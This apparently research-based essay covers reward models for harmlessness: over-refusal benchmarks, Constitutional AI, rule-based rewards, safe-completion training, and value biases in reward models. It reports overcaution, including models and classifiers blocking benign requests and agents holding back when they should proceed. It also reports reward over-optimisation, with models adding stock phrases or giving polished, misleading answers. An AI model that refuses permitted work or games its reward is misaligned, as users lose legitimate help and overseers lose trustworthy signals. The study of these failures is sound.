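| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01 | 96.94 | 0.59 | 99.54 |

The website's instructions made every model safer but slightly more likely to refuse a benign request. However, the models with the most refusals were not the safest, so over-refusal is not simply a result of making a model safer. Without instructions, Fable 5 refused far fewer benign requests than Sonnet 5 and gave harmless responses slightly more often.

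These rates are much lower than Jordan's, partly because the prompts differ. Anthropic's tests also left out the separate classifiers that screen Fable 5.1's traffic, which the company expects to keep blocking some benign uses. In Jordan's test, a classifier blocked 17.4 percent of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, in addition to the model's own written refusals.

Such blocks can affect a large share of a user's requests. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well language models simulate environments in text, Fable 5.1 refused 40.9 percent of the items and the older Fable 5 refused 80.2 percent. Nearly all of these refusals came with a notice that the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) similarly reports that Fable 5 returned only six scorable answers on a rare-disease benchmark because the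 system blocked the other requests before the model wrote anything. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused none of them.

Agents can over-refuse too. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether an agent goes ahead with a workplace action or holds back. Across 30 model configurations, agents held back in 28.1 percent of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0 percent of the cases where they should have held back. About half of the cases were designed to provoke over-refusal, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. More reasoning did not necessarily help. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly held back in 16.1 percent of cases with minimal reasoning and 33.9 percent with high reasoning.

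A model that gets better at refusing harmful requests can still get worse at accepting legitimate ones. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Companies use many kinds of training on these models, so we can't tell from these results how much of the over-refusal comes from a reward fitted to harm labels.

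### Collecting fresh labels

Bai and colleagues blamed their reward models' unreliability at high scores on a lack of labelled examples in that range. About once a week, they had crowdworkers compare replies from their latest models, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new language model. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies less varied, so they collected comparisons from several versions of the model at once.

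In a controlled test, researchers trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from the start of the project and another on the same number drawn from three of its stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data, though the test covered only helpfulness.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of relabelling, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. With one round of labels, the true score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained.

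Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting each round from the original language model was also safer, because new labels often failed to repair a model that was already over-optimised. The language model had 410 million parameters and the reward models had at most 160 million, which is tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers may not hold for larger models.

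Waiting for a new round leaves the reward model out of date. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes small updates to the reward model during training that use information from inside the model being trained.

Collecting new labels is the most direct way to correct distribution shift. But if annotators are still asked which reply is least harmful, the new labels won't fix the flat refusal, because annotators will choose it in every round.

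### Changing the mix of prompts

Bai and colleagues used a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which gives helpfulness more influence on the trained model and needs no new labels. But it doesn't change how the reward model ranks replies to a harmful request, and traces of the habit of recommending therapy remained in later models. Dai and colleagues' adaptive multiplier also gives helpfulness more influence when the average cost is low.

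OpenAI trained a model that refused everything because the training data had too few examples of bad refusals of safe prompts. Safe prompts that look dangerous, like those in WildGuardMix, target this problem because a reward model trained on them has to learn which requests deserve a refusal.

A small number of mislabelled examples can greatly change what a reward model prefers. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, fitted reward models to 186,000 examples of how users reacted to a chatbot's replies. Users often complained when the chatbot rightly refused a request, so the researchers corrected 572 labels that would have counted those refusals as bad. When a prompt called for a refusal, a 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred the refusal 28.5 percent of the time without the corrections and 90.4 percent of the time with them.

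But accuracy on safe prompts, where the helpful answer was the right choice, fell from 97.0 to 72.0 percent. Changing about 0.3 percent of the data had turned a reward model that undervalued refusals into one that often overvalued them. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the boundary is fragile. A sensible precaution, which the researchers didn't test, would be to add a similar-looking safe prompt, with a helpful answer marked as better, for each corrected refusal.

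### Ensembles and KL penalties

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that exploits one model's mistakes should score poorly on the other models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied this idea. Developers can use the average of the scores or, more cautiously, the lowest.

Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the newest one alone. Taking the lowest score became more competitive with larger reward models, and by the fourth round it came close to the results of pooling all the data. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed to score each response. Its main limitation for harmlessness is that reward models trained on the same kind of judgement will all score a flat refusal highly.

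A KL penalty limits how far training moves the model, whatever mistakes the reward model makes. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. For a given divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the gold score, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. DeepSeek similarly limited over-optimisation by using learned rewards only near the end of R1's training. With either method, developers need a separate measure of quality to know when to stop.

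The penalty can also favour refusals. Suppose the starting model gives a stock refusal to 40 percent of harmful requests and a careful explanation to 0.1 percent. Always giving the refusal produces a divergence of ln(1/0.4), or about 0.9, while always giving the explanation produces a divergence of ln(1000), or about 6.9. The explanation must therefore score about 6β higher than the refusal to offset its larger penalty, where β is the strength of the penalty.

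This difference is negligible at the value of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used. Training can still seldom reward the explanation, because the model writes it only once in a thousand attempts. Developers can make such answers more common by first training the model to imitate good examples. They also need a reward that scores the explanation above the refusal, which OpenAI's safe-completion training aims to provide.

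## Can written rules and AI graders replace the human labels?

Changing the question that annotators answer means paying for a new set of labels. If a language model answers the question instead, developers can reword it and relabel the whole dataset automatically.

### AI comparisons under written principles

Anthropic's 2022 paper *Constitutional AI* describes a chatbot trained without any human labels of harm. The researchers wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

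In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered red-team prompts, often harmfully. The researchers had it criticise each answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. For example, when a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app. In the rewrite, it called getting into the wifi an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The criticisms were often inaccurate, but the first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The researchers then fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers.

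The second stage replaces the human harm labels with labels from an AI grader. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt, and the grader compares them using one of the principles. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The grader must answer A or B, and the probabilities it assigns to each answer become the label. If it gives A 80 percent, the reward model learns to predict an 80 percent chance that A is better.

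The researchers generated 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and trained a single reward model on them and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. So people still supplied more than 40 percent of the comparisons, though none of those about harm.

Rounding the grader's probabilities to 0 or 1 gave much worse results. When the grader wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 40 and 60 percent. Without the limit, the trained model gave more extreme responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60 percent preference corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between the two responses' scores, and a 99 percent preference to a gap of 4.6.

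Crowdworkers judged the new models less harmful than models trained on human harm labels that were about equally helpful. The new models were also almost never evasive. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using AI labels, because the instructions also differed. The human labels came from the earlier project, whose instructions favoured evasive replies, while crowdworkers in the new test were told to mark evasion down. New human labels collected under the new instruction might have narrowed the gap.

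AI labels did not prevent over-optimisation either. With too much training, the models became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to red-team prompts. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model said the idea was false and harmful, then told the user they were "valued and worthy". The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

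### Turning a policy into yes/no questions

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI objected that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the grader to decide what counts as harm. A company with a detailed content policy wants the grader to apply that policy. They also noticed that language models answer narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. Their method, rule-based rewards, therefore divides the policy into narrow questions.

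1. The researchers write propositions, which are statements about a response that are either true or false. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, that it says it can't comply, that it criticises the user, and that it carries out at least part of the request.
2. Rules state which propositions should be true for each type of request. A refusal of a request for malware should include an apology and no criticism of the user. For a safe request, any refusal is a fault.
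3. An AI grader reads the prompt and response and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability of "yes" becomes a number called a feature. Further features combine several propositions, for example into the probability that the response is an ideal refusal. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the type of request.
4. The reward adds a weighted sum of the features to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model:

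total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, including an ideal response and some with deliberate faults. For every pair in which the rules rank one response above the other, the loss is

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better response)

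The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. In an invented example, the helpfulness model gives working malware a score of 1.5 and a polite refusal 0.2, so the loss is 2.3. The rules then add a weight of +2 for refusing and −2 for complying, and the grader is 95 percent sure of each answer. The refusal's total rises to 2.0, the malware's falls to −0.3, and the loss drops to zero. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

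People labelled 518 responses for this method, while the human-labelled alternative needed ratings of about 23,500. Of the 518, 268 were responses to requests the model should answer, 132 to requests it should refuse outright, and 118 to requests about self-harm. The researchers marked which propositions were true of each response, then reworded the grader's prompts until its answers mostly matched their own. The largest grader reached 93.6 percent accuracy, and the next largest reached 74.8 percent. Accuracy may be lower on new text, because the researchers tuned the prompts on this labelled set.

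The grader runs during reinforcement learning, so it penalises the model being trained as soon as that model refuses a safe request. This avoids the problem with OpenAI's model, which refused everything because its reward model was trained on too few examples of bad refusals.

However, the rules work only if each request is assigned the right type, and here an automated classifier assigned the types. Human annotators disagreed with it on about 15 percent of the prompts it marked as safe to answer. On those prompts, the rules would have rewarded the model for complying with requests that the annotators thought it should decline.

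### Did the rules beat the human labels?

Mu and colleagues compared three large models: one trained only for helpfulness, one also trained on human safety labels, and one that used the rules. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had produced them. The last column shows how Llama Guard 2, Meta's guard model, classified responses to 790 harmful prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations.

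| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content, human evaluation (%) | Safe prompts not refused, human evaluation (%) | Safe responses to harmful WildChat prompts, Llama Guard 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.64 | 98.13 | 85.67 |
| Human labels | 100.00 | 84.70 | 98.76 |
| Rules and AI grader | 97.27 | 97.01 | 95.19 |

The model trained with rules refused only about 3 percent of safe prompts, but it also produced some disallowed content. The researchers combined the first two columns into an F1 score, which was 97.1 for the model trained with rules and 91.7 for the one trained with human labels.

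That score overstates how well the rules worked. The model with no safety training scored 95.8, so it also beat the human labels on this measure. The human evaluation used 283 safe prompts and only 70 that called for an outright refusal, so even a model that obeys every request would rarely produce disallowed content. On WildChat, where all the prompts were harmful, Llama Guard 2 flagged 4.8 percent of the responses from the model trained with rules and 1.2 percent of those from the model trained on human labels. A developer who worries much more about dangerous answers than about unnecessary refusals could reasonably choose the human labels.

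The team's automated tests used the same grader as the training. Its yes/no answers determined whether a response was unsafe or a refusal, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes could have scored too well. The test prompts were new, and the tests didn't use the fitted weights, but the researchers acknowledged that errors in training and testing might still be correlated. The results give no sign that this inflated the score of the model trained with rules. The automated tests found 93.95 percent of its responses free of disallowed content, which is lower than the figure from human evaluators. Llama Guard 2, which was not used in training, ranked the three models in the same order for safety.

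The human labels might also have done better with more balanced data, and the rules can make up for some of their faults. Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human labels cut a medium-sized model's over-refusal by about 16 points.

A model trained with only 518 human-labelled responses, the same number as the rules needed, refused more safe prompts than models trained with either the full human data or the rules. The comparison is rough because different annotators produced the two sets of 518, but it suggests that a small number of labels is more useful for checking a grader than for training a reward model.

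### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Under OpenAI's rules, the model was still meant to either answer or decline based on the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this can fail. They used two wordings to ask o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to refuse harmful requests, for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

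Their alternative, safe-completion training, scores what the model writes. One score, s, measures how well the response follows the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another, h, measures how helpful the response is, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product, h · s.

A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. For a request for dangerous instructions, the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

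| Response | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and a safe alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General overview with one risky detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The flat refusal now gets very little reward, so the model can get more by explaining its refusal. Multiplying the scores also means a severe violation gets no reward, however useful the answer is. But a mild violation can still increase the reward, as the last row shows, so the result depends on how the safety score treats borderline answers.

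OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity at the same time. Under the old version, the model was supposed to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the response would make harmful action materially easier, so the model may describe common methods of car theft in general terms but may not give usable instructions. The model should still refuse if the user states an intention to harm someone.

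To isolate the effect of the new method, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions. Three to five people, who did not see OpenAI's policy, reviewed each pair of responses to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Responses rated safe (%) | Judged more helpful (%) |
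|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87 | 30 |
| Smaller model, safe completions | 90 | 53 |
| o3 | 85 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 90 | 56 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The first two rows are the better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 also differ in architecture, data and general ability. Helpfulness improved greatly in both comparisons, and safety improved slightly.

AI graders found larger differences between the production models on about 9,000 prompts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The graders rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions about dangerous biology, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

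In the controlled experiment, the graders' helpfulness scores for malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but this result was close to guaranteed because the scale gave a flat refusal the lowest score. The smaller safe-completion model also did slightly worse than its refusal-trained counterpart on malicious prompts about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues suggest that its extra failures were mostly minor.

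### AI graders in 2026

More recent systems differ in what they show the grader. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection trained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. An AI grader determined the safety reward by classifying each response as an answer, a refusal, or a pivot, which is an offer to help with something else. A response passed if it answered a harmless request, or if it refused or pivoted on a harmful one.

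This grader also received context that BeaverTails' annotators never had. It received the earlier messages for conversations with several turns, the plain request that the attacker had disguised for jailbreaks, and the unsafe action that the model was supposed to avoid for agents.

The reward is cruder than OpenAI's. A flat refusal and a redirection to something useful both pass, so the reward does not favor redirecting over refusing. Reflection's evaluation scores responses in a similar way, and an answer to a harmful request fails even if it leaves out every dangerous detail.

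Reflection first trained a "teacher" model for safety and general behaviour, then trained Beam to imitate this teacher and another trained for reasoning and coding. During reinforcement learning, the safety teacher's rate of refusing or pivoting on harmful requests rose by 8.3 percent in relative terms, while its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5 percent. The imitation stage partly reversed both changes. The training data had five harmful tasks for every harmless one, which may explain some of the shift towards refusal. Mu and colleagues found that changing the ratio of harmful to safe prompts directly traded safety against over-refusal.

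Model size also affected refusals. In an early experiment, Reflection increased the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or method. Over-refusal fell by 48.7 percent in relative terms, but the pass rate on harmful requests also fell, by 3.1 percent. A larger model can probably tell harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately, but that would not make it worse at refusing the harmful ones, so part of the change may be a general shift towards answering. The finished Beam refused or pivoted on 88.9 percent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 percent of harmless ones, so over-refusal remained common.

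Another approach is to build the written criteria into the reward model. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that write a short critique of two responses before choosing the better one. They first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, code and safety. A single student model then wrote its own critiques, and the relevant specialist scored each token by how likely the specialist would have been to write it.

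During this step, the safety specialist was given a page of criteria that the student did not see. The criteria require judging a response by what it gives the user rather than by its tone, because a disclaimer is not evidence of safety. Under them, harmless requests that sound alarming should get a real answer. A refusal is not automatically safer than an answer, and a refusal that includes harmful methods is worse than one that leaves them out. The student learns to judge as if it had read the criteria.

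In one test, a user asked for the best way of "destroying" an opponent in chess. One response declined and lectured the user on sportsmanship, and the other gave brief advice on strategy. A reward model trained on all three subjects at once preferred the lecture because of the user's "negative intent", while the student model preferred the advice.

Adding the criteria for all three subjects raised average accuracy by 1.7 points over 12 sets of test comparisons, with the largest gain in safety. It also made the critiques about a quarter longer, so each reward takes more compute. Su and colleagues tested only how well the models judged responses, so their results don't show whether a chatbot trained with these rewards would refuse less. The criteria didn't replace labelled data, since the safety specialist learned from 24,885 labelled comparisons, many of them from WildGuardMix.

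### What graders take from their own training

Mu and colleagues moved safety feedback from people to a language model, and warned that this could magnify the model's biases. Their grader was fine-tuned on examples of helpful conversations, without safety training. They chose it because it was more precise at recognising disallowed content than a safety-trained version, whose training to refuse might have biased what it classed as disallowed.

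A grader's mistakes are also harder to average out than a crowd's. If one annotator mistakes African American English for hostility, others may outvote them, but a grader that makes this mistake can repeat it in every label. Asking the same grader again won't help, and other models may share the error. Su and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own method, because the student learns a specialist's confident mistakes.

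Narrow questions reduce this risk but don't remove it. A biased grader is less likely to err when checking for an apology than when deciding whether a response is "judgmental", because people from different backgrounds may read the same sentence as criticism or as friendly bluntness. Mu and colleagues tested the grader's accuracy on each proposition, but they averaged over 518 examples, so the grader could perform poorly on one dialect or group without the average showing it.

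### Harms that are hard to write down

Mu and colleagues said their method suits behaviour that people can describe in explicit, easily checked rules, and would be harder to apply to a task like writing a good essay. Some harms are also hard to describe in such rules. A yes/no question can detect a slur, but it is much harder to write one that detects an answer that gradually encourages someone's delusion. Sparrow's 23 specific rules missed some harms that people found when given only a general instruction.

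OpenAI's guidance has since moved further towards judgement. In October 2026, the company reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to "exercise good judgment" where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. Firm safety boundaries remain, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), but models must also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

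A rule about style, such as keeping an apology short, is easy to turn into a proposition, but "Consider the foreseeable consequences" is not, because a grader applying it has to decide which consequences matter. Mu and colleagues wanted to remove this discretion, which Constitutional AI leaves to the grader.

Worked examples could narrow that discretion, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Mowshowitz also considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the change may be smaller than the reorganisation makes it appear. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI has said that its models don't yet fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

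### The work that stays with people

AI graders reduce the number of human labels needed, but people still have to decide what the rules say. Anthropic's researchers described their choice of 16 principles as ad hoc and thought a wider group should write future versions. OpenAI's method requires people to have already agreed on which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond to each kind. These choices affect every label, so a carelessly written principle can do more damage than a careless annotator. However, outsiders can read all 16 principles, which would be impractical with tens of thousands of comparisons.

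People also have to check the AI graders. For its safety evaluation, Reflection used conversations written entirely by people, who also labelled how harmful each request was. Three annotators then classified the model's behaviour in 600 responses, and the AI grader agreed with their majority 91.5 percent of the time, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. This shows that the grader can recognise a refusal, but in this evaluation people made the more contentious judgement of whether a request was harmful.

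Checking a grader against a policy can't reveal mistakes in the policy. The people who compared GPT-5 with o3 used their own standards of harm and rated about 10 percent of GPT-5's responses as unsafe or borderline. Some of those ratings may be errors, and others may reflect harms that OpenAI's policy allows. A grader that applied the policy perfectly would miss those harms, so developers need some labels from people who haven't read the rules.

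*Constitutional AI* warns of a related danger in its own method. If developers no longer need people to label harmful responses, they may release a model whose responses few people have read.

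## How far does a harmlessness score stand in for human values?

Developers treat the resulting score as a measure of harmlessness, whether people or AI graders supply the labels. Papers often describe such scores as a proxy for human values, which can mean three things, each requiring different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the score predicts its own annotators' labels. Researchers can test this by comparing the score with labels held back from training. A broader claim is that the score predicts what people in general judge harmful. Testing this requires judgements from people outside the annotation team, on text from other sources. The strongest claim is that the score tracks what people value. Agreement with people's judgements can't establish this alone, because people sometimes approve of a response only because they haven't noticed what is wrong with it. Researchers would also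 need cases in which someone has checked which response is better, including some where avoiding harm conflicts with honesty or usefulness. The better response would still have to score higher after researchers had trained a model to maximise the score.

### Predicting the annotators

A reward model can predict its annotators' judgments fairly well on text like its training data. The first cost model that Dai and colleagues trained matched about 96 percent of held-out safety labels and 74 percent of harmlessness comparisons.

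Bai and colleagues also checked whether their reward models' scores correctly predicted how often workers would prefer one reply to another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, workers should prefer a reply that scores 1 point higher 73 percent of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher 88 percent of the time. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched these rates very closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident, meaning workers chose the higher-scoring reply a little more often than predicted.

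This accuracy lets developers use a rise in reward to predict people's preferences. If a new model's replies score 1 point higher than the old model's, workers should prefer them about 73 percent of the time. But the prediction holds only for people similar to the workers and for scores within the range the researchers checked, and intensive training pushes scores beyond that range.

Even an accurate harmlessness score, like a harm classifier's output, reflects how predictable a judgement is, not how much harm a response does. Bai and colleagues wrote that there was "no good reason" to use the score directly as the reward, and that they did so for simplicity, following earlier work. They thought penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve a model's worst responses.

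### Agreement beyond the annotators

The best evidence for the broader claim is that Bai and colleagues' reward model scored 86 percent on a separate test. The test contains pairs of responses that Anthropic had prepared for earlier research, with one in each pair marked as more helpful, honest or harmless. The reward model did much better than language models that had not trained on the comparisons. People averaged 75 percent on the test, according to the team behind PaLM, a Google language model.

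A reward model can beat the average person if people make different mistakes, because training it on thousands of labels averages out many of those mistakes. Another result from the same project fits this explanation. On about 320 examples, the largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from the crowdworkers' choices.

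Anthropic wrote the test and decided which answers were correct, so the 86 percent mainly shows that crowdworkers' labels can produce a score that agrees with the company's own standard, which is not necessarily that of people in general. The figure also combines three qualities, so a reward model could do well overall while being weaker on harmlessness.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with a wider public. Elle turned survey questions and other data into multiple-choice questions, used each model to score every possible answer, and converted the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. Elle then compared these with the percentages of people who chose each answer. A fit of 1 means the two match exactly.

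On PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models and their feedback, the fit ranged from 0.732 for Beaver RM to 0.930 for a reward model based on Pythia, a family of open language models. Beaver RM comes from Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF project and, judging by its name, seems to be the project's helpfulness reward model, not its cost model.

These figures are hard to interpret because a reward model can get a high fit by scoring all answers about the same. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a question with two answers. A reward model that scores both answers equally gets a fit of 0.91, while one that correctly favours the majority's answer by 3 points gets only 0.62. The Pythia model may therefore have done well because its scores differed little between answers.

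Elle's comparison of demographic groups is more informative. On questions from US opinion surveys, the seven reward models tended to have a similar order of best-matched to worst-matched groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views poorly. Indecisive scores could explain part of this too, because they match a divided group better than a united one. Still, a reward model that matches the public on average can match some groups much better than others.

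### Polished answers that mislead

Bai and colleagues' reward model made three of its wrong choices on the Anthropic test with very high confidence. In each case, the better response was an admission of ignorance, while the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading. For example, the model preferred an explanation of US presidential elections that gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win, instead of 538.

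The labels may have contributed to these errors, along with the reward model's unfamiliarity with human-written text. The instructions told workers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to choose honest responses, but workers can't penalise mistakes they don't notice. If they usually missed subtle mistakes, the reward model would learn to favour answers that sound well informed.

Training against these scores made larger models more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. So the labels contained useful information about honesty, although the researchers didn't expect this kind of training to be the best way to make models honest.

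These errors count against the most ambitious claim, since people who ask how an election works want a correct answer. They also matter for harm. An annotator who doesn't know the safe dose of a drug may label a dangerous answer harmless, and the reward model will then learn to give such answers high scores. A second annotator with the same gap in knowledge would agree with the first, so comparing their labels wouldn't reveal the error.

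### Does helpfulness bring safety with it?

More encouragingly, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning with a helpfulness reward made a medium-sized model safer, even though the helpfulness data contained no requests for unsafe content. They suggest that the data encouraged politeness, which may correlate with safety. If they are right, people's everyday preferences contain some information about harm, and a reward model can learn it without harm labels.

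The effect had limits. Three automated judges assessed how a large model trained only for helpfulness responded to harmful prompts from real users. They rated 69 to 86 percent of its responses safe, compared with about 99 percent or more for a model also trained on human safety labels.

On requests that called for a refusal, the helpfulness reward model also gave similar scores to perfect refusals, clumsy refusals and answers with forbidden content. It therefore seems unlikely to have trained the model to recognise which requests to refuse. A general change in tone, as the politeness explanation suggests, is more plausible.

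Bai and colleagues found that workers could provoke harmful responses far more easily from models trained only for helpfulness than from models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is consistent with the OpenAI result from Mu and colleagues, because helpfulness training can make a model somewhat safer and still leave it easy to misuse. Mu and colleagues compared a model before and after helpfulness training, while Bai and colleagues compared two finished models.

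### Harmlessness without helpfulness

Bai and colleagues also tested how well training on harmlessness transfers to judging helpfulness, and vice versa. They trained a series of reward models on about 42,000 comparisons each and varied the share about harmlessness from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, with the rest about helpfulness. The models trained on only one quality did far worse than chance at choosing the better reply on the other.

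A reward model that had learned nothing relevant would pick the better of two responses about half the time. To do much worse, it must have learned to favour the worse response. For example, if it has learned from red-team conversations that declining is better than giving detailed instructions, it will prefer "I can't help with that" to a clear explanation when a user asks how to fill in a tax form.

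The reversal does not always happen. Siththaranjan and colleagues later trained a reward model only on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and it chose the more helpful reply 49.5 percent of the time. That is about chance, so even this model would be useless for judging whether an answer helps anyone.

Combining the two kinds of data largely solved the problem, especially in larger reward models. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in training lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in a 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5 percent in a 52-billion-parameter one. The researchers suggest that a reward model trained on both may first identify the kind of request and then apply the standard that fits it. Larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

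A harmlessness score reflects one thing people care about, under the conditions in which annotators considered it. People who worry about bank robberies don't think refusing to explain a tax form is a good answer, but a reward model wouldn't learn this from a dataset of only red-team prompts.

### Similar training, different values

Christian and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models trained on the same judgements often rank words like "love" and "freedom" differently. The ten open models in their one-word experiment all agreed with each other to some extent, but their rankings varied a great deal. If reward models measured human values accurately, those trained on the same judgements should produce much the same rankings.

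One developer had trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data. When scoring answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to "love" and related words, while the one based on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest. The researchers saw the Gemma model's low scores for violent words and slurs as a sign of harmlessness training, and the Llama model's low scores for computer code as a sign of helpfulness training. But both models were trained on the same data, so different training goals can't easily explain the contrast.

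Non-committal answers such as "depends" and refusals such as "impossible" scored well both when the question asked for the best thing ever and when it asked for the worst. This suggests that a reward model can favour an evasive answer whatever the question.

Comparing ten existing models isn't enough to establish what caused the differences, because base model and benchmark rank overlapped. The three models ranked highest on the RewardBench benchmark were all based on Gemma, and six of the other seven were based on Llama. When the researchers analysed base model and rank together, rank accounted for most of the effect that had seemed to come from the base model.

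### What reward models inherit

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues investigated the base models directly. They used words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. They asked the same ten reward models 27 positive questions, such as what the greatest thing ever is, and 27 negative ones.

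On positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on negative questions. The difference was of medium size, and it was relative, since Llama-based models still favoured communion words, with an average of 3.67 among their ten highest-scoring answers compared with 2.33 agency words. Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words in their top ten.

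The language models that the reward models started from showed the same split, both before and after their developers had trained them to follow instructions. To compare any two language models, the researchers rearranged the formula for the best possible trained model so that it gives the reward that would change one model into the other:

implied reward = β · log( probability under model 2 / probability under model 1 ) + a constant

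Suppose Gemma answers "freedom" 5 percent of the time and Llama answers it 40 percent of the time. With β = 1, the implied reward for "freedom" is ln(8), or about 2.1, higher than for a word that both models use equally often. (The percentages are invented.)

Very rare words can distort this measure. If one model produces a meaningless word once in a million answers and the other once in a billion, the logarithm is 6.9, although both models use the word too rarely for anyone to notice. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the word's average probability under the two models. This gives 0.47 for "freedom" in the example and about 0.000003 for the meaningless word.

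"Freedom" had the highest score for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, and "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting symbol. The researchers compared 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally widened as the models got larger.

### The controlled training runs

To test whether preference data removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models in pairs, one from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and one from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Both models in a pair had the same data and training settings. One pair used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and four others used between 13,000 and 106,000 from a separate collection.

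The researchers saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 training steps. In the Skywork runs, the gap between Gemma and Llama was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and the Llama model's scores rose for words such as "families". About a third of the way through training, the rankings settled and the remaining gap stopped shrinking.

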